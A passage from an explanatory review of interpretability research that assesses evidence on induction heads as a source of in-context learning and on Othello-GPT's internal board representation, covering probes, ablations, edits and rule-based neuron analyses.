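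One post in the series, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes a test on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no neurons. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers measured the model's loss after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two heads received an unrelated text, so running them on the real text lowered the loss by 0.053. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of this reduction it preserved.

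The standard explanation preserved only 35%. It makes separate claims about three things, and the researchers also tested these one at a time:

- The head copies the token itself, unchanged by the first layer (90%).
- The keys come only from the previous-token head (79%).
- The query comes only from the current token (51%).

They then tried more complicated explanations. Allowing for the average effect of all the first-layer heads raised the figure to 62%, and letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%. The second increase fits the idea that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do, which would make them a little more like a longest-match predictor.

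The remaining problem was that three first-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the current token. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token head unaltered, they recovered 91%. When they instead treated the three heads as always attending to the current token, they recovered 86%.

The 86% is more informative than the 91%, because explanations that rule out less score higher, and one that let the heads use everything would score 100%. The researchers also developed these explanations by trial and error on a single model, so another model might need different ones. The researchers had asked some of the people behind the original induction-head work to guess the standard explanation's score. The guesses were about right, so those people evidently regarded the explanation as a simplification.

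The claim about copying therefore holds only in a weaker form. The two heads clearly help the model where repetition is useful, and the previous-token head supplies much of what they need. But a copy of this circuit built from the two-step description would lose about two thirds of the original's benefit.

### The case for most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues made the boldest claim, but described their evidence for it as preliminary and indirect. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

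The first of their six arguments was about timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. The measure of in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

The second argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from changing the architecture so that a head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it. This provides the shift that normally requires a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models could learn from context, and deeper models started to do so earlier in training.

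The third argument came from removing heads one at a time, which suggested that almost all in-context learning in small models without neurons came from the induction heads. The fourth was that some induction heads in the largest model also did more abstract tasks, such as translation. The fifth was that the known mechanism should help with in-context learning, and that the smallest models seemed to have no other mechanism that could explain it. The last was that large models looked like small ones on every measurement the researchers could make in both.

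They rated how strongly each argument supported the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Argument | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
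| Some heads do abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The mechanism is known | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong | Medium | Medium |

The overall ratings for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *something* were strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

For large models, then, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests mainly on timing. Olsson and colleagues themselves pointed out the main weakness of this evidence, which is that other combinations of heads might form at the same moment, and large models have room for many more of them.

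Their measure also has two odd properties. It ended up at about 0.4 in every model that had induction heads, whether the model had two layers or 40. Large models predict better than small ones, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text, and the measure ignores everything before the 50th. In small models without neurons, removing most of the heads that weren't induction heads raised the measure. The researchers thought this happened because damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for context to improve.

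Five weeks later, Quanta Magazine (2022) described the work somewhat less cautiously. It reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale models, and that induction heads appear to contribute strongly to some of those models' remarkable behaviours, including arithmetic.

### Heads that carry the task

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than a falling loss. They show a model a few solved examples, such as English words with their French translations, and ask it to solve a new one. Two teams had found heads that seem to carry a compact summary of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make it perform the task without any useful examples.

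Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's activations with their average on intact examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

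The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But in most of the models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

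To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while keeping the top 2% of induction heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, with 100 prompts for each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model.

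The result reversed when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of later context more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from using the same term for two abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison is somewhat uneven. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for how they attended to random text. It is therefore not very surprising that function-vector heads matter more in few-shot tasks, even though Yin and Steinhardt tested the heads on tasks they hadn't used to choose them. But the difference in selection can't explain why removing induction heads was no worse than removing random ones.

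Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, roughly when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier, which then fell, while no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. To test this, someone would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still formed.

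### More practice at copying

If induction heads were the main source of few-shot learning, we might expect a model to benefit from extra training on copying. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some trained only on ordinary text. Others also saw strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. These strings became rarer as training went on. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

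The extra practice didn't reliably improve few-shot learning. It made almost no difference on standard tests, and on simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when trained only on ordinary text. The practice made strong induction scores appear in earlier layers in the two smaller models, but it had the opposite effect in the largest.

Sabry and Belz then removed either the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores or the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in the models' scores on the simple tasks, as a percentage of the original score.

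| Parameters | Training | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Ordinary text | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | With copying practice | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Ordinary text | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With copying practice | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Ordinary text | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With copying practice | −14.5% | −2.6% |

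At every size, removing induction heads did more damage to the model trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more.

The numbers support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the order reverses for the middle size, where the model with copying practice lost 14.1 points and the ordinary one lost 10.4. At the largest size, the ordinary model showed stronger signs of induction and also depended on it more. The smallest size is the only one where the model with more visible induction clearly depended on it less. At that size, removing random heads from the ordinary model *improved* its score by 17%, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

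Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. This doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's results, because Sabry and Belz used mostly smaller models and didn't protect function-vector heads from removal.

### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model depends on induction heads also varies with how it is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second, a "grown" model, started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. The third, a "looped" model, had 28 different layers but ran eight of them twice.

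Kapl and colleagues used Yin and Steinhardt's method of removing one kind of head while protecting the other. Removing a large enough share of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both on few-shot tasks and in their use of later context. The looped model's best induction heads scored close to the ordinary model's, so the scores didn't show that it depended on them more.

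In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Counting all 12 as separate evidence of convergence would therefore overstate the case, because training produced the solution twice and duplicating layers then produced most of the others.

Even so, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did in all three models. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning is therefore probably wrong for few-shot tasks in models with billions of parameters. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for the fall in loss over a long text in most of the models tested, but that comparison leaves out every other mechanism, so it doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the fall. The original claim is well supported only in small attention-only transformers,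 where Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong.

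## Othello: evidence for a board inside the network

An induction head copies something that is already in the text. Researchers can use board games to test whether a network can also work out something that isn't in its data. A list of moves determines the position on the board without describing it. If a network trained only on such lists stores the position, researchers say it has a world model, an internal representation of the state of the thing the data describe.

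In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and the list of moves does not record these changes.

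In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4.

On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network on data that left out every game opening with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

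### Reading and editing the board

The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer.

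A nonlinear probe might be able to compute the board from traces of the moves, even if the network never did. Probing an untrained network tests this, because its activations also contain traces of the moves. The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25.4% of the time on those activations, so the trained network must do most of the computation of the board itself, unless the untrained network scrambled the moves too badly for any probe to use.

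Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal board by editing that board. They chose a square, adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe predicted a different colour there, and then had the network predict the next move. They counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed, judging legality by the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

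This is strong evidence because the probe was trained only on discs. Its training did not cover which moves become legal when a disc changes colour, so the rest of the network must have supplied that connection.

### Mine and yours

Since linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had failed because of the labels. Using the same network, they relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%.

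A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. For a disc on a given square, let m be +1 if it is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when

m × t = +1

If the network stores m, a linear probe can read it. To read the colour, a probe has to multiply m by t, which a linear probe can't do. For a black disc that stays black, m is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so you can't tell the colour from m alone. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, which is probably how the original probes succeeded.

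The 75% accuracy is close to what a probe would get by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of the others. About 47% of squares are empty on average over a game, so such a probe would be right 47% + 26.5% = 73.5% of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probes achieved almost exactly that on the untrained network. With the labels black and white, then, a linear probe recovered little more than which squares had discs on them.

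Legal moves in Othello depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move, so swapping every colour and also whose turn it is leaves them unchanged. People describe the board as black and white because they see those colours, but for a network that predicts both players' moves, "mine" and "yours" is the simpler description. With permutations, researchers expected matrix multiplication and found evidence that seemed to confirm it. With Othello, the expected description in terms of black and white hid a simple structure that was present in the network.

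Changing the labels after a failed test can also produce false matches, but this change was small, followed from the rules of the game, and came with a separate test. Nanda and colleagues edited the board inside the network by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer, such as the direction for "this square is mine". This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit, so it worked as well as the earlier step-by-step method.

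Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got nearly the same probe results. The highest accuracy was 75.8% for black and white, and 99.5% for mine and yours.

### What a probe can find by itself

A common objection to this kind of research is that a probe finds whatever it is trained to find. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) gives a clear example. Baldwin generated games whose players favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. He then used a probe to predict the favoured corner from the activations of a network trained only on unbiased games.

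That network did not need to represent favourite corners, but the probe was right 93% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Discs pile up near the favoured corner, so a probe that can decode the board can also compute the corner from it.

One way to measure this problem is to give the probe a task on which the network can't have helped. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed doing this with random labels. If a probe can learn those too, its success on the real labels means less. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their measure as:

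selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises Hewitt and Liang's, in which each word keeps the same random label throughout. "Love", for example, would always be a noun or always a verb. The best strategy is then to memorise the labels, which makes the control a poor imitation of a real language task.

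The Othello studies mainly used a different control, which keeps the labels but probes an untrained network. (Nanda and colleagues list an accuracy of about 35% for theirs, which is worse than always answering "empty", so it may be an error rate. Either way, the accuracy is far below 99.6%.) This control addresses the worry that the probe computes the board from the moves, but not Baldwin's example, where a trained network stores one thing and the probe uses it to work out another.

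Edits are better at exposing that problem. Baldwin also trained a network on the biased games, and a probe for the favourite corner reached 99% on that network. Editing the corner could change the network's top prediction, but the old favourite move still scored higher than the other legal moves. Stronger edits made the predictions incoherent.

Edits to the board worked much better, though not perfectly. In one case, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. In a more drastic test, Baldwin overwrote all the activations after a middle layer with values calculated from a different game's board. The network's predictions then mostly fitted the new board. The later layers must need little besides the board, since the edit would have destroyed nearly everything else stored there.

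Hazineh and colleagues found cases where a probe could read the board but edits to it had no effect. This happened in a single-layer network, which still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, where the probe was 99.5% accurate. By those last two layers, the network has probably already used the board to choose its moves. But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the editing method may be at fault.

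### A definition of a world model

Researchers have often disagreed about world models without agreeing on what the term means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose conditions that experiments can check:

- A simple function, such as a linear probe, turns the network's activations into a simplified state of the world.
- No equally simple function gets that state from the input. If so, the world model is "learned".
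- No equally simple function gets it from the output. If so, it is "emergent".
- Changing the stored state changes the output in the way the state predicts. If so, it is "causal".

Othello-GPT meets the first condition if we label discs "mine" and "yours". It meets the second only in part, because whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, and a network can store that without learning anything difficult. Who owns each disc is harder to compute, because it depends on every capture since the disc was placed. The third condition seems to hold because different boards can have the same legal moves. The edits satisfy the fourth condition.

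The definition also includes a stronger condition, causal completeness, which requires the stored state to determine the output entirely. Othello-GPT probably fails it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which a probe read the whole board correctly, and the first at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the 30th move onwards, the predicted moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. The network may therefore have other ways to find legal moves late in the game, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that it combines a world model with "brittle heuristics".

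Their definition is weaker than the phrase "world model" might suggest. It requires a network to represent the current state of the world but not to simulate what would happen next. All three authors had also worked on the original Othello study, so unsurprisingly their definition fits Othello-GPT. But it can exclude other networks. Hazineh and colleagues' edits suggest that the one-layer network, for example, fails the causal condition.

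### Seven language models

A probe requires someone to choose the labels, so Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that didn't depend on labels. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven learned to make legal moves, and each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time.

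Their main evidence for a board is a score they call "unsupervised grounding", which, despite its name, compares two models with each other and not with the board. The procedure searches for a linear map that makes one model's final-layer activations resemble the other's, without using information about which activations come from the same position. The score is the average similarity between the matched activations. Researchers first used this mapping technique to match words in two languages without a dictionary.

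This calculation doesn't involve the board, so two models could score highly because both store the number of moves so far, or the most recent move.

The scores raise further doubts. The paper's summary reports up to 99% accuracy, but the highest score in its main results is 97.2%, which measures the similarity between Bart and Mistral rather than accuracy. When Yuan and Søgaard gave the procedure the correct pairs of points to learn from, the same two models scored only 79.1%. Correct pairs should help, so a high score may not mean that the procedure has matched the right positions.

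The models in these comparisons had also trained on only 20,000 games. The top predictions of those trained on random games were illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so high similarity between them is poor evidence that they stored an accurate board. The paper reports no scores for untrained models.

Yuan and Søgaard's scores give some support to the universality hypothesis, because models with different designs seem to arrange their activations in similar ways. But the earlier edits are much better evidence that this shared arrangement includes a board. Yuan and Søgaard disagree, concluding that their results are much stronger evidence for a board than the earlier ones.

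### Changing the rules

Similarity scores like these need a baseline, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide one for a related comparison in *MetaOthello*. They trained eight-layer transformers on mixtures of two games and compared the directions that linear probes found for each game's board. After the best possible rotation, even random directions had an average similarity of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match.

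Each mixture combined two of these four games, usually ordinary Othello and one other:

- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move next to any of their own discs.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

In the mixture of Classic and Iago, the two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.03 before rotation, no better than chance, and 0.98 after it, far above the baseline. A single rotation of the activations from a Classic game was also enough to make the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, in every layer but the last. The stored board therefore doesn't depend on what the squares are called.

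Comparing games with different rules is a more demanding test. The same opening moves can leave different discs on some squares in NoMidFlip and Classic. The directions for the two games differed most on the squares where the discs were most likely to differ. By the last layer, the chance of a different disc accounted for 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed. Such a precise pattern would be unlikely if the network stored only a vague correlate of the board.

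On the squares where the games agree, the network can use the same board for both. Editing one game's board with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using its own probe, even for DelFlank. A few components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which rules the network applied. After openings that were legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The Classic moves normally received 48% of that probability, and steering those few components could raise their share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

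One result is also some evidence against the objection that probes find whatever we look for. Few DelFlank games remain legal under Classic rules for long, so a network trained on both games gains little from tracking a DelFlank board once a game has stayed legal in Classic for a while. In such games, the DelFlank probe's accuracy fell to about 67%, while the Classic probe's stayed at about 99%. The DelFlank probe was trained on more typical games, which may explain some of the fall. But the probe evidently couldn't compute the DelFlank board whenever the network didn't represent it.

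Chawla and colleagues tested only one size of network and trained it on equal numbers of games from each pair. Their results show that the stored board follows the rules of the training games in this setting, but we can't assume that larger models trained on messier data would share representations in the same way.

### Squares and colours

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from common parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state (mine, yours or empty). It also learns how to turn the network's activations into a matrix B, and then gives each combination of square and state a score:

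score = rᵀBf

The directions for "C3 is mine" and "C3 is yours" now must share the vector for C3, and "C3 is mine" and "D6 is mine" must share the vector for "mine". Despite this restriction, the probe was 99% accurate, with 58% as many adjustable numbers as the linear probe. When the researchers compressed the linear probe to about the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and states, its accuracy fell to 85%.

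The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, although the probe was given no information about where the squares were. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were.

To check how much of this layout came from the network, Lee and colleagues then replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards. The figure was still 24%, compared with only 3% for boards with randomly coloured squares. So some of the layout comes from the positions that occur in Othello, probably because nearby squares tend to have related states.

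Lee and colleagues also edited the board with the new probe, which worked about as well as editing it with the linear one. This is little extra evidence that the network represents squares and colours separately, because both probes push the activations in nearly the same directions. The researchers don't claim that it does, and they point out that someone has to know which structure to look for before building a probe like this.

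These studies give good evidence that the network stores a board and uses it to choose moves, as an ordinary Othello program does. They don't establish how it computes the board from a list of moves. An ordinary program would usually update its board after every move, and a game can have 60 moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it can't carry out those updates one after another. They did find that it represents which discs the latest move flipped, which is the information an update would need.

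## Othello: how the board is computed and what the predictions rely on

A programmer who wanted to list the legal moves in Othello, given the moves played so far, would probably write two routines. The first updates the board after each move, in order. It places the new disc and scans outwards from it in each of the eight directions. If it passes over one or more opposing discs and then reaches one of the mover's own, it flips the discs in between. The second routine runs once, after the last move. It scans from every empty square in the same eight directions and marks the square as legal if a disc there would flip at least one opposing disc. Both routines are short because the same few lines work for every square and direction.

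Researchers have read and edited Othello-GPT's counterpart to the programmer's board. But the network can't fill in that board as the first routine does, and the number of layers is only part of the reason. A transformer computes activations for every move in the list, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If the network finishes the board for move 19 in its fifth layer, the first five layers at move 20 can't use it and have to work from rougher versions.

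The network doesn't need step-by-step updates to work out which squares are empty. An occupied square in Othello never becomes empty again, so the network only has to record which squares have appeared in the list of moves. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the input marks the square just played, and some attention heads in the first layer pass this information on to later moves.

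### One rule for one column

Working out who owns each disc is harder. A companion case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one example through the network. Its letters label the rows, so A4 is on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below it.

The example comes from early in a game, just after a player has moved to A4. After the first layer, a probe gave roughly equal odds that the disc on C4 was "mine" or "yours". After the second layer, it correctly gave "yours". Neuron 421 in the second layer accounted for about 37% of this change, and about 60% of that neuron's activation came from the move to A4. The effect of the move through this neuron therefore accounts for 20% to 25% of the change.

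Across 50 games, the neuron's behaviour fitted a simple rule:

If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" is the right label after a capture, because the captured discs now belong to the player who just moved and it is the other player's turn. But the rule doesn't check most of the conditions for a capture, including whether B4 and C4 held opposing discs and whether the line ends in one of the mover's own.

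In six of the 50 games, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive. In seven others, both squares were occupied but at least one disc should have been "mine". The neuron became active anyway and pushed the board the wrong way. Later layers corrected the error by the fifth layer. In the remaining 37 games, the rule was right about both B4 and C4.

The case study also shows how the network implements part of the rule. A neuron in the first layer inhibits neuron 421 if nobody has played B4 yet, using information from three attention heads. A similar mechanism presumably exists for C4, but the case study doesn't test for it.

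### From one rule to a bag of heuristics

The case study was part of a 2024 project whose members concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board with a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, with no general procedure behind them. Neuron 421 fits this, since its rule applies to one column below one square and not to similar positions elsewhere. The researchers also saw the probe's reading of many squares fluctuate over the first five layers. We would expect this if the network adds up many rules that are usually right and sometimes cancel each other's mistakes.

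The researchers also found local rules for choosing legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and 610 neurons each detected, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that make one particular move legal. Neurons of this kind in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of all the patterns.

In the fourth to seventh layers, blanking the neurons for a move lowered its probability by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, blanking them raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggested that this helps the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, to match the random games it was trained on.

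They presented the bag of heuristics as their best guess in an interim report, and said they couldn't rule out that the network also contains a succinct algorithm. That caution was justified, because they had studied only one ownership rule in detail, hadn't traced all of it, and it explained less than a quarter of one change to one square.

### Could the rules be a loop written out in full?

Some researchers replied that a large set of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. A computer running a program that loops over the squares carries out a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine made all these checks at once, someone examining it would find many separate rules and no loop. A general routine for spotting a pattern anywhere on the board wouldn't save a transformer much, because the transformer would still need a copy for every square.

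If this reply is right, we should ask whether one short description generates all the rules. For legal moves, it largely does. The 1,036 patterns are exactly the checks that the programmer's second routine makes, so a neuron that reliably detects some of these patterns performs part of that routine. The A4 rule, by contrast, is a shortcut because it flips discs without checking who owned them, which a written-out version of the first routine would never do. It is right most of the time and relies on later layers to handle the other cases.

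In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found a mechanism closer to the first routine. Most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves and usually give less weight to moves further back. Maar proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from the boards stored at earlier moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped the disc. In one game, the network had wrongly stored D3 as white, although a move two turns earlier had turned it black. At the next move, attention in the second layer used that flip to correct D3 to black.

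In this account, each layer copies a rough version of the previous board and improves it, which is an imprecise form of the programmer's update. To test this account, Maar predicted the attention layers' output from a few stored quantities, mainly the colours and the latest flips. The prediction gave the same colour as the real output 81.8% of the time, while guessing between the two colours would match about 50% of the time. Maar calls the mechanism a rough approximation.

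Maar also tested whether individual neurons follow rules for flipping discs, such as "flip one disc if the line ends at C2". Many neurons had weights that seemed to fit such rules. For each move, Maar blanked every neuron except those assigned to the rules that applied, and checked whether the network still flipped the right discs. The network did no better than when all the neurons were blanked, except in later layers, where many neurons had been kept.

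Maar considers this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, but warns that the test covered one narrow family of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that a few dedicated neurons carry out each flip than against the hypothesis in general. Neuron 421 accounted for only about a third of the change to C4, so it would probably fail such a test too.

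### An automatic search for rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fits a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from a sequence of up to four yes-or-no tests on the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explain more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Two of the paper's five authors had worked on the 2024 project.

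Singh and colleagues then replaced these neurons' outputs with their trees' predictions, in several layers at once, and the network still chose legal moves with high accuracy. Blanking the same neurons made accuracy drop sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. This is good evidence that the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute.

The researchers ran a finer test of whether the neurons respond to the particular patterns in their trees. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as lines in different directions, and blanked the neurons that respond to one of them. Outside the central 16 squares, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions containing only the pattern whose neurons were blanked, and in 0.76% of positions containing only the other pattern.

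That tenfold difference is the most favourable comparison. The average drop in probability was only twice as large in the target positions as in the others, at 6.2 percentage points against 3.1. In about two thirds of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it, as Singh and colleagues also conclude.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studied a smaller network trained on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang replaced each layer's neurons with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Short rules described 58.1% of the units in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in the sixth. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, had found the most rule-like neurons in later layers. The two studies used different networks, units and thresholds,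 so their results don't directly contradict each other. In both, short rules leave much of the computation undescribed.

### Illegal moves

The programmer's routines never produce an illegal move, so the network's errors could help show how its method differs. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those legal only for the other player. Over 1,000 games, the probability Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Its top prediction can still be legal almost every time, because most of the probability remains on legal moves.

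We would expect approximate rules to make more errors as the game goes on, but almost any learned method probably would too, because late positions are more varied than early ones.

Cao and colleagues also looked for traces of illegal moves in the activations. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three types. A second method, which needed no labels, measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers didn't test whether the network uses these traces.

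### Different routes to the same board

Choosing legal moves can be a weak test of whether a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

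They proposed two stricter tests. The first uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board, which should allow the same continuations. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one list, then checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other list. If any move failed, the pair scored zero. The second test uses lists that lead to different boards and looks for continuations that are legal from only one of them. It measures how many of these distinctions the network makes, and how many of the distinctions it makes are correct.

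Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two networks from the original Othello study, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many games stayed legal.

| Network | Same board, same continuations | Distinctions that are correct | True distinctions made | Legal games with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
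| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Without detours, both trained networks produced legal games every time.

The score of 0.00 for championship games may exaggerate the problem. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them will give some legal moves a probability close to the 1% threshold. If a move gets 1.1% after one list and 0.9% after the other, the network fails. After random games, legal moves have similar probabilities, usually well above the threshold. But the detour test doesn't depend on this threshold, and it shows the same contrast.

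*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the contrast to coverage. Random games reach many kinds of position, while good players reach only a small fraction of the positions the rules allow, so a network can predict their moves without learning the rules in full. Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues partly supports this. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the network trained on random walks did much better than those trained on efficient routes. However, it also had about 30 times as many journeys to learn from as the network trained on shortest routes. It still treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time, so broad coverage doesn't guarantee a coherent map.

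These results limit what "heuristics" can mean for the network trained on random games. Its rules, whatever they are, combine so well that its predictions depend almost entirely on the board, as a program's would.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

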